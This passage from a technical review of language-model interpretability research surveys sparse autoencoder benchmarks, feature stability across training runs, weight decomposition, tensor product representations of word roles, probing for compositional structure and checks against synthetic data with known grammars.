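| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
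| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A single run of the older sparse probing test could not reliably detect a difference of 0.03, the gap Korznikov and colleagues found between trained autoencoders and those with a frozen decoder. For TPP, the smallest difference a single run could reliably detect is nearly as large as the score itself.

SCR and TPP have a more serious problem. Chanin trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them repeatedly during training. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell over time, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse. SCR also fell for two of the four autoencoders at its standard setting of 10 features.

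Researchers mostly use benchmarks to choose between similar designs. To test this use, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three random seeds each and evaluated each run at ten checkpoints. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished differences between the variants from noise across seeds and checkpoints. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and the other three are RAVEL's combined score and the newer sparse probing test with one and with five features. On several other scores, including the older sparse probing test with one feature, each seed produced a different winner. The variants' features may be similar in quality, so a measure that ranks them equally may not be at fault. But a researcher who trained each variant once would still see a winner, mostly by luck.

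### SynthSAEBench

A measure can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built an artificial test with known features that resembles a language model more closely than the one with 3,200 independent features. It has 16,384 feature directions $f_i$ in 768 dimensions, and each hidden state is

$$h = b + \sum_i c_i\, f_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero. On average, about 34 features are active. A few are common and most are rare. Two thirds of them form 128 trees, much as "golden retriever" belongs under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature in a tree can be active only if the one above it is, and features directly below the same one, such as "dog" and "bird", exclude each other. There are also random correlations between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of only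 4,096 features, since a real model probably has more features than any autoencoder.

They score the learned features in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned direction $d_j$ with a different true one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then takes the average:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |d_j \cdot f_i|.$$

$L$ is the number of learned features, $N$ is the number of true ones, and all directions have length one. The F1 score treats each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it resembles most. The score is high only if the detector rarely misses that feature and rarely activates when it is absent.

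Autoencoders that reconstructed hidden states well often did not learn good features. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best features, with an F1 score of up to 0.88, but poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which choose features one at a time to explain whatever remains of the hidden state, had the best reconstruction but poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained even more of the variance by exploiting accidental overlaps between feature directions, while both of its feature scores fell.

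Korznikov and colleagues also ran their autoencoders on this benchmark. TopK scored highest and Matryoshka lowest. They used their own training settings and a different score, the average similarity between each true feature and the nearest learned one. The ranking of architectures therefore seems to depend on the training settings and the score. For TopK, allowing 100 active features instead of 20 raised this similarity from 0.64 to 0.83.

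Chanin's audit used SynthSAEBench to check the measures on 35 trained autoencoders, three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one built from true features. Sparse probing with one feature had a rank correlation of 0.70 with MCC when the concept was a single feature that the dictionary could be expected to contain. With 16 features, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its standard setting had no correlation with MCC (−0.03). With SCR at its standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one, and with 500 features SCR's correlation with MCC was −0.64. Autointerp and RAVEL need real text, so the audit could not check them this way.

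Autoencoders fall short even where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the problem lies in the architectures and their training, not in the hypothesis. Their experiment shows that the architectures are flawed, but it cannot rule out that the hypothesis also fails in real models.

### Comparison with supervised probes

Ordinary probes, trained with labels for each feature, reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features of SynthSAEBench, compared with 0.88 for the best autoencoder. Chanin cites similar results for real language models. In one 2025 study, probes on sparse features did worse than plain logistic regression on hidden states, including when labels were scarce or unreliable and when the test data differed from the training data. In another, prompts and the difference between two average hidden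 states each steered a model's output better than sparse features did.

A supervised probe is usually the better tool for detecting a property that researchers can already name and label. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can also be used to look for properties that nobody has thought of. These comparisons provide little evidence of how useful it is for that purpose, which is also the one where success is hardest to verify.

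### Do separate runs find the same features?

If features are real parts of a hidden state, autoencoders with different random starting points should find the same ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on hidden states from GPT-2, changing only the starting point. For each feature $d_i$ of one autoencoder, they computed the share of the other 95 that contained a similar feature:

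$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big].$$

About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 10 percent were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5 percent of the other runs. Removing a set of stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of text, such as capital letters or fragments of words.

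Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features, though not necessarily all, come from a choice between equally good descriptions. If a group of true features lie in one plane, many sets of directions describe points in that plane about equally well, so every run can find the same plane but divide it differently. In a simulation with 80 features in general position and 20 confined to a plane, nearly every run found the 80, while learned features in the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different runs also spanned nearly the same subspace, although the individual directions differed. For these features, the subspace is a better candidate for a real part of the hidden state than any single direction in it.

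Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which autointerp fails to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but the features could still get high interpretability scores. The autoencoders therefore find something in the trained model that is absent from the random one, which is the best available reply to the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues. However, a stable feature isn't necessarily a true one, because every run might merge "plural" and "key" in the same way. Greater stability can also come with worse reconstruction. ReLU autoencoders had 81 percent stable features but explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK.

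Learning reproducible features takes much more training data than reaching good benchmark scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction and several benchmark scores were close to the reference's. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched the same reference feature, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the percentage of shared features rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 17 percent with 25 million and 29 percent with 50 million.

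An observation by Korznikov and colleagues helps explain this. When one JumpReLU autoencoder was 5 percent of the way through training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, close to the final 0.86, but most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. An autoencoder can thus learn to reconstruct hidden states before its features settle.

### Decomposing the weights instead

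Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply the assumption of decomposability to a model's weights instead of its hidden states. They argue that features describe the intermediate results of a computation but are hard to relate to the weights that carry it out. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

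$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top.$$

Each piece measures how far its input points along one direction $v_c$ and writes the result along another direction $u_c$. For example, one piece might respond to a plural subject and make the model more likely to predict "are". $\Delta$ is the remainder that the pieces don't capture, and training keeps it small.

For every token, a second network assigns each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. If the importance is 0, it should be possible to remove any part of the piece without changing the output. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues replace $W$ with

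$$W' = m_\Delta\, \Delta + \sum_c m_c\, u_c\, v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1,$$

and measure the change in the model's predicted probabilities with the KL divergence. They choose some of the multipliers $m$ at random and others by an adversarial search for the most damaging combination. Training reduces this damage while also keeping the importances low.

Testing many combinations matters because the effects of different pieces can cancel out. Suppose one piece raises the score of "are" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together could miss them. Removing either one alone would change the score by 3.

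The same requirement discourages the method from splitting one mechanism into many narrow pieces, because the test can switch on several of these pieces at once and their combined output would be wrong. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 each time. For transcoders, which approximate MLP blocks with sparse features, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

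Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 had some importance for any one token. Keeping only those pieces raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The decomposition did less well on the adversarial test, which searches for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps, compared with 67 when all the weight matrices were set to zero. Some of these combinations therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every such attack, which leaves open how much robustness to require.

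When each method was trained with its usual objective, VPD predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both used the same objective, although VPD performed better on objectives it had not been trained for. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but some appeared to contribute to two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along $v_c$ or in the opposite direction. VPD also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. If a model's computation doesn't separate this way, dividing up its weights will not produce meaningful parts either.

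## Testing whether representations are composed from parts

A sparse autoencoder identifies the parts of a hidden state but not how they fit together. If the features for "dog", "bites" and "man" are all active, the list is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". A model that handles both sentences correctly must encode the difference somewhere, perhaps by building each sentence's representation from the words and their roles by a consistent rule.

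If a model composes a sentence's hidden state from its words and their roles according to a rule, a researcher who knows the rule can compute that state from the words and roles alone and substitute it for the real one without changing the model's output. Moving a word to another role in the hidden state should have the same effect on the output as moving it in the sentence. The rule should also hold for combinations of words and roles that the researcher did not use to find it.

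### Binding words to roles

Cognitive scientists call the problem of encoding which word has which role the binding problem. Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s, solve it by multiplying before adding. Each word is a filler with a vector $f$, and each role, such as subject or object, has a vector $r$. Their outer product multiplies every entry of $f$ with every entry of $r$, which gives a matrix. The sentence is the sum of these matrices:

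$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top.$$

Take the fillers dog $= (2, 1)$ and man $= (1, 3)$, and the roles subject $= (1, 0)$ and object $= (1, 1)$. We can leave out "bites", which has the same role in both sentences. Adding the word vectors gives $(3, 4)$ either way, but the tensor products differ:

$$\text{dog bites man: } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

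$$\text{man bites dog: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unbinding recovers the word in a given role by multiplying the matrix by a vector $u$ whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. For the subject, $u = (1, -1)$. Multiplying the first matrix by $u$ gives $(2, 1)$, the vector for "dog", and multiplying the second gives $(1, 3)$, the vector for "man". Such a $u$ exists for every role whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

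This would also solve the agreement problem. If a model encoded "the keys by the cabinet" with one role for the head noun and another for the modifier, a later layer could use two linear steps to unbind the head noun and read off its number, which is plural. For "the cabinet by the keys", the same steps would give singular.

Hidden states do not come as matrices, so researchers write $T$ as one long list of numbers and apply a linear map and a constant:

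$$h = W\, \mathrm{vec}(T) + b.$$

A tensor product representation is a sum with one vector per word–role pair, which fits the linear representation hypothesis. It also requires the vectors for "dog as subject" and "dog as object" to be built from the same vector for "dog".

### Replacing hidden states with tensor products

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether trained networks have hidden states of this form. They stored a network's states for many inputs and specified by hand which filler had which role in each input. They then fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to make the tensor products match the stored states as closely as possible.

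The first networks were small recurrent ones that compress six numbers into a single hidden state and then copy or reverse the list. When Zhang and McCoy gave the second half of the network a tensor product instead of the real state, the output was correct 99.97 percent of the time. The tensor products explained 94 percent of the variance on average. They explained only 83 percent for one network that reversed lists, but its output was still always correct, so the unexplained variance was not necessary for the task.

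For language models, they used sentences of the form "the chef will help the poet", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and took the last layer's hidden state at the full stop. The tensor products explained 64 percent of the variance in OLMo-2-13B, 71 percent in Qwen3-8B and 74 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. For three embedding models, the figure ranged from 90 to 94 percent.

The fit leaves a quarter to a third of the variance unexplained. Only three words vary in these sentences, and the fitted filler vectors had enough dimensions for each word–role pair to take any vector. Apart from fitting error, the unexplained variance must therefore come from particular combinations of words, which a sum of separate word–role pairs cannot capture. For example, the model might encode something only when a chef helps a poet.

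The fixed template also made it easy to choose the roles. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) compared several sets of roles in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. For recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters, roles that count positions from both ends gave at least 99.98 percent correct output in each of ten training runs. Counting from the right did almost as well and counting from the left did badly, which makes sense for a network that has to output the last letter first. Giving every letter the same role, which ignores order, worked only for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter.

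Having more roles did not guarantee a better fit. The 729 roles defined by a letter's two neighbours fit worse than the 21 roles defined by its position counted from both ends. A good fit also does not show which roles the network itself uses. A network that counts only from the left would fit the two-sided roles as well as it fits left-only roles, because the fitted model can treat roles that differ only in distance from the right end as the same.

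McCoy and colleagues also studied the hidden states at full stops in seven language models, using sentences with more varied grammar. They trained a new network to reconstruct each sentence from the state at its full stop. Positions counted from both ends of the sentence fitted these states much better than syntactic roles did, so the states mainly record word order. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the new network reconstructed 71 percent of sentences exactly from the real states and 96 percent from the tensor products. They think the real states have the same structure with some noise, which the tensor products remove. This is plausible, but the tensor products were also computed from the correct words and positions, so they may have restored information that the real states had lost.

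### Deriving other methods from tensor products

If hidden states are tensor products, several established methods should work, and Zhang and McCoy show why. Additive analogies are the simplest case. Replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject changes the hidden state by

$$W\, \mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{lawyer}} - f_{\text{doctor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big),$$

whatever the verb and object are. The difference between two sentences therefore carries over to any other pair that differs in the same way.

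A linear probe for the subject amounts to unbinding. It approximately undoes $W$, multiplies by the unbinding vector for the subject, and compares the result with each word's vector. Zhang and McCoy built such probes from the fitted tensor products without further training. The subject probe was 100 percent accurate for EmbeddingGemma, compared with 99.8 percent for an ordinary trained probe, but only 89.6 percent accurate for ModernBERT, compared with 99.3 percent.

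A sparse autoencoder can have one feature, whose strength is computed by unbinding, for each word–role pair, such as "doctor as subject". In at least 94.9 percent of comparisons, a pair's feature was stronger in a sentence that contained the pair than in one that did not.

Predicted hidden states can also reproduce the effects of activation patching, which swaps hidden states between sentences. Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "actor". They computed a replacement hidden state by adding the predicted difference between "actor" and "linguist", rather than taking one from a sentence about a linguist. Across layers and positions, the effects of the computed and real swaps had a correlation of at least 0.9998 in all three language models.

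However, these derivations do not require a tensor product. Analogies, swaps and autoencoder features would work just as well in a model that had an unrelated vector for every word–role pair and added up the vectors for the pairs in its input. Linear probes would too, if the vectors were sufficiently distinct. Since the fitted tensor products were flexible enough to imitate such a model, their success on familiar pairs cannot show that the representations of "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" have anything in common.

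### New pairs of words and roles

A better test leaves some word-role pairs out of the fitting and checks whether the fitted model can predict their vectors. This works if the vectors for "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" both come from a shared vector for "scientist", but not if they are unrelated, because then one gives no information about the other.

Zhang and McCoy withheld one number at each of the six list positions. On lists with at least one withheld number-position pair, replacing the hidden states still gave the correct output 94 percent of the time on average, and 82 percent in the worst case. For the embedding models, explained variance fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

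McCoy and colleagues ran the same kind of test on language models and compared the results with a demanding baseline. If $n$ pairs in a sentence are new, a fitted model without shared vectors could at best place all the familiar words correctly and guess the order of the rest, with a $1/n!$ chance of being right, or one in six for three new pairs. The fitted tensor products did substantially better than this for the full stops of all the language models, and for GPT-OSS-20B on all but arithmetic among six reasoning and grammar tasks. To check the method, McCoy and colleagues built networks with and without shared vectors, and it succeeded only on those that had them.

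The withheld pairs were new to the fitted model but not to the network under study, and networks often do badly on combinations new to them. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that training may produce regular representations only for the combinations it contains. This can happen in a lookup table of word vectors. The vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" might form a perfect analogy, but if "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have put its vector in the right place.

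### Moving a word to another role

McCoy and colleagues then studied GPT-OSS-20B on arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced the hidden states of all input tokens that varied between examples, at every layer. With the best roles, which describe a token's place in the task (such as "second letter of list x"), accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the model's own on every task. Each token's hidden state combines that token with all the tokens before it. But the researchers' parsing program identified these places, so the replacement test alone is weak evidence that the model identifies them too.

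The edits are better evidence, because they start from the model's own states. To move a word from one role to another, McCoy and colleagues computed

$$h' = h - W\,\mathrm{vec}(f \otimes r_{\text{old}}) + W\,\mathrm{vec}(f \otimes r_{\text{new}}).$$

Unlike an interchange intervention, this edit uses nothing from another sentence. One task was to put a sentence into the present tense. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model should write about "polite economists" after the edit. The edits succeeded 98 percent of the time for adjectives, 89 percent for prepositional phrases and 96 percent for relative clauses, where one verb in the output also had to change from singular to plural. The average over 31 types of edit was 90 percent.

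Editing only the word's own hidden state still worked almost as well for replacing the word, but worked much less often for moving it to another role. The model apparently keeps a word's identity mostly at its own position and spreads structural information over other tokens. A researcher who swaps the hidden state at a single token could therefore wrongly conclude that the model does not use a role.

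### Predicting a phrase from its two halves

Other studies ask whether a phrase's representation can be predicted from those of its constituents, without specifying any roles. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, took 823,000 phrases from a corpus of parsed English and split each in two, following its syntax. They ran BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT on the whole phrase and on each half separately. The formula that usually predicted the phrase best was

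$$h(ab) \approx \alpha\, h(a) + \beta\, h(b) + c,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are single numbers and $c$ is a constant vector. In BERT, the first half of a phrase had a weight of 12 and the second a weight of 20. Since the weights differ, this sum depends on the order of the halves.

Similarity scores between predicted and real states were very high, partly because these models' hidden states all point in roughly the same direction. Liu and Neubig therefore also measured how close each prediction came to a randomly chosen phrase, and the formula was still the best in most cases.

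People also rated how far the meanings of 1,001 phrases follow from their parts. If the models represent these meanings, the hidden state of a phrase like "gravy train", whose meaning follows only partly or not at all from its parts, should be harder to predict from the states of its parts than that of "population growth". Human ratings and predictability had correlations of only −0.05 to 0.19. When people judged that one half of a phrase contributed more to its meaning, the phrase's hidden state was closer to that half only 44 to 53 percent of the time. For instance, one model's state for "noble gas" was closer to "noble" than to "gas".

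A phrase's hidden state may be predictable from the phrase's parts because it mostly records which words the phrase contains. The state for "gravy train" would then be predictable from "gravy" and "train" whether or not the model also encodes what the idiom means. High predictability would show that something is composed regularly, but that something could be the wording rather than the meaning.

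### Merging the hidden states of a constituent

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs*, looked for the layer at which models combine tokens into words and phrases. They reasoned that after this layer, merging the hidden states of those tokens into one should have little effect on performance. The models had to name a word from its definition, or give a synonym or a more general term. Aljaafari and colleagues then averaged the hidden states of each word's tokens. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on definitions they had originally answered correctly.

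| Depth at which merging starts | GPT-2 large | Gemma-2B | Qwen-3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 23.5 | 12.3 | 25.0 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 31.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Merging usually reduced accuracy most in the early layers. Merging whole phrases identified by an automatic parser also reduced accuracy. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models assemble tokens into units over many layers rather than in a single layer.

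The results are compatible with that conclusion but do not establish it. Averaging discards the order of the merged tokens, so it would also damage a model that had bound every word to a role. It also produces hidden states that the later layers have never received. Merging does less harm near the end, but this is expected because few layers remain for the error to spread through. Showing that constituents matter would require comparing these losses with those from merging arbitrary groups of neighbouring tokens.

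### Adjectives, nouns and answers

A model may represent a combination correctly but still answer questions about it incorrectly. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared models' representations with their answers in four model families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a larger model. One task is to judge whether a sentence still follows when an adjective is removed. "She set a new record" implies that she set a record, but "They arrested an alleged thief" doesn't imply that they arrested a thief. Another is to judge whether an adjective carries over to a more general noun, as it does from "red car" to "red vehicle" but not from "small elephant" to "small animal". A third involves distinguishing words like "trenchcoat", which is a kind of coat, from words like "turncoat", which isn't.

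Linear probes predicted the right answers to the first two tasks from hidden states better than a random baseline in all models, often best in the middle layers. For the third, similarities between hidden states served instead of a probe, with the same result. The models' own answers were much less consistent. These are F1 scores on the first task:

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
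| Llama 2 | 78.0 | 18.0 | 78.5 |
| CodeLlama | 78.5 | 75.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.6 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.5 | 29.6 | 59.8 |

Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably form compositional representations but do not consistently turn them into correct answers. They also say their experiment does not show whether the models use the probed information.

Some of the inconsistency may have a simpler cause, which is that some models tend to give the same answer whatever the question. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on the first task, and five scored exactly 33.33 on the second. A model scores 33.33 if it gives the same answer to every question and both answers are correct equally often. Some of the high scores on the first task may therefore come from models favouring the more common answer, and some of the low scores from models favouring the less common one. The probes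 were trained on labelled examples and may have learned to compute some of the answers themselves.

### Encoded linearly but not linearly recoverable

A probe can also fail on a combination that the model does represent. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Concepts are linearly encoded if the hidden state is a weighted sum of their directions. They are linearly recoverable if a linear function of the hidden state returns their strengths. When there are more concepts than dimensions, concepts can be linearly encoded without being linearly recoverable.

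Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show this. Let their directions be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, let their strengths $z_1, z_2, z_3$ lie between 0 and 1, and let at most two be active at once. The hidden state is

$$h = (h_1, h_2) = (z_1 - z_3,\; z_2 - z_3).$$

Suppose a probe has to say whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. With $z_1 = 0.6$ and $z_2 = 1$, the state is $(0.6, 1)$. With $z_1 = 0.6$ and $z_3 = 1$, it is $(-0.4, -1)$. The answer is "yes" both times, so a linear probe that gets both right must also say "yes" to the point halfway between them, $(0.1, 0)$. But that is the state for $z_1 = 0.1$ alone, where the answer is "no". Yet the strength is fully recoverable with a non-linear formula:

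$$z_1 = \max(0,\; h_1,\; h_1 - h_2).$$

For larger numbers of concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare theoretical results on how many dimensions are necessary. If $k$ out of $d$ concepts are active at once, non-linear recovery needs on the order of $k \ln(d/k)$ dimensions, and linear recovery within a fixed error needs on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\, \ln\frac{d}{k}.$$

With a million concepts and 100 active at a time, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. Hidden states in a typical transformer have 4,096 dimensions. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures are rough. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, the factor for non-linear recovery was about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840, still well below 4,096.

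### Probes and autoencoders on new combinations

Ordinary test data can hide the problem. Suppose that in the three-concept example, the first and third concepts each occur only with the second during training. The rule "$h_1$ is above 0.5" is then always right. But if the first and third concepts occur together for the first time, with $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.6$, the third cancels part of the first, so $h_1$ is 0.3 and the probe gives the wrong answer.

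The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes each strength with a single linear function, then applies a non-linear sparsity rule. In the example, $z_1$ equals $h_1$ when the second concept is also active, and $h_1 - h_2$ when the third is active instead. No single linear function gives both, so an encoder with one feature per concept will be wrong for at least one combination. Training favours accuracy on the combinations that occur in the training data.

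The alternative is to search for the best strengths separately for every hidden state, as classical sparse coding does:

$$\min_z\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions. The search takes many steps per hidden state, but the search itself does not depend on which combinations were common in training.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data with 50 to 10,000 concepts and withheld some combinations from training. They used each method's output to predict whether one concept's strength was above 0.5. When given the true dictionary, the search was about 97 percent accurate on the withheld combinations at every size, so the information was recoverable. With up to 500 concepts, a search that also learned the dictionary reached 92 percent, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe. Probes on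 autoencoder features did not consistently outperform probes on the hidden states.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to the dictionary. When they kept the dictionaries that the autoencoders had learned and replaced the encoders with the search, the recovered strengths hardly improved. Many of the learned directions were far from any true one, and no method of finding strengths can make up for that. The encoder also has a weakness, as the three-concept example shows, but correcting it makes little difference while the directions are wrong.

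Classical dictionary learning isn't a ready solution either. It recovered 100 concepts almost perfectly from about 1,000 training examples, while autoencoders still did worse when given more data. With 5,000 concepts, however, it did no better than the autoencoders, and the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

On real hidden states the differences were small. Averaged over eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, probes were 95.8 percent accurate on the strengths from classical dictionary learning, 95.6 percent on the raw hidden states and 94.6 percent on autoencoder features. None of these tasks withholds combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural language benchmark that does. Grammatical number would be an easy place to start. A researcher could train a probe for the subject's number on three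 of the four combinations of singular and plural nouns, then test it on the fourth, with phrases like "The keys to the cabinet".

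## Checking methods on models and data whose workings are known

Nobody designed the mechanisms inside a naturally trained language model, so researchers have no known correct explanation to check a proposed one against. Suppose a probe finds no sign that a model represents the subject of "The keys to the cabinet are". The model may not represent subjects, the probe may have missed the representation, or fluent English may not require one. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) point out in *Transparency at the Source* that researchers cannot tell which is true without an independent standard.

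To check an explanation method against a known answer, researchers can generate the training data from known rules, write a known algorithm into a transformer's weights, or train a transformer to follow a known algorithm. The first approach provides the weakest check, because the rules determine what a model has to learn but not how it computes its answers. The agreement benchmark for attribution methods has the same limitation.

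### Text from a known grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema trained small language models on text whose exact probabilities they could calculate. They generated the text with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules with probabilities. One rule might turn a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another might turn a noun into "keys". They estimated the rules from 500,000 automatically parsed book sentences, splitting categories such as "noun" into narrower ones where this made the sentences considerably more probable. They used the finished grammar, which had 2.5 million rules, to generate 7.5 million sentences.

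The usual measure of a language model's predictions is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid \text{context})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity for natural text, but here it follows from the grammar. For a model that reads from left to right, the true probability of the next word is

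$$P_G(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) = \frac{P_G(w_1 \dots w_i)}{P_G(w_1 \dots w_{i-1})},$$

where the probability of a partial sentence is the total probability of all sentences that begin with it. For a model that fills in a missing word, Jumelet and Zuidema add up over the grammatical categories $c$ that the word could have:

$$P_G(w_i \mid \text{rest}) = \sum_c P_G(c \mid \text{rest})\, P_G(w_i \mid c).$$

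A small version of GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 192.8, about 5 percent above its minimum of 183.1. A small DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that fills in missing words, reached 71.1, about 11 percent above its minimum of 63.9. Both models had learned the distribution well, and GPT-2 came closer to its minimum even though its task leaves more uncertainty.

A part-of-speech probe on DeBERTa's hidden states was about 90 percent accurate on words absent from the probe's training data. The probe tended to do worse on words where DeBERTa's predictions were further from the true probabilities (rank correlation −0.51). Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that a model must represent parts of speech to predict words well. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because some words may be difficult for both the model and the probe. Knowing the grammar that generated the data let them measure DeBERTa's errors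 exactly, but it didn't show whether DeBERTa uses what the probe found.

The generated text is also less predictable than English. GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 115.0 when trained on the original sentences, which is lower than even a perfect model could reach on the generated ones. The grammar must have lost some of the cues that make real text predictable, perhaps including relations between particular words, such as dogs barking more often than cats.

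### Two algorithms for the same arithmetic

Researchers can compare specific algorithms by using a simpler language. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained networks to solve expressions like (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). They mainly analysed a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a state. The state in this GRU had only 15 numbers.

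At least two algorithms solve every such expression. A recursive algorithm works out each bracket separately and stores unfinished results for later. A cumulative algorithm keeps a running total, so it only has to remember whether to add or subtract what is inside each bracket. They reach the same answer through different intermediate values:

| Just read | Recursive | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
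| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Last bracket | −1 | −1 |

A diagnostic classifier is a probe that predicts the value a proposed algorithm would hold after each symbol. Hupkes and colleagues trained linear ones for the cumulative and recursive algorithms. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predicted and actual values had a correlation of 0.95 for the cumulative algorithm and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another classifier predicted with 93 percent accuracy whether the cumulative algorithm would add or subtract next.

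But Hupkes and colleagues describe the GRU's strategy as a rough approximation of the cumulative algorithm. The classifiers did well on expressions whose brackets open at the start, such as (((1 − 2) − 3) − 4), and badly on those whose brackets close at the end, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). If the GRU followed the algorithm exactly, the opposite should happen, since only the first kind requires recalling an earlier sign after a bracket closes. The decoded totals also changed a little at every symbol, whereas the algorithm's total changes only when it reads a number.

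This comparison is more informative than a single probe's accuracy, because a classifier that was good at arithmetic should have done well for both algorithms. Still, it shows only that a linear probe can decode the running total more easily, not that the GRU uses it.

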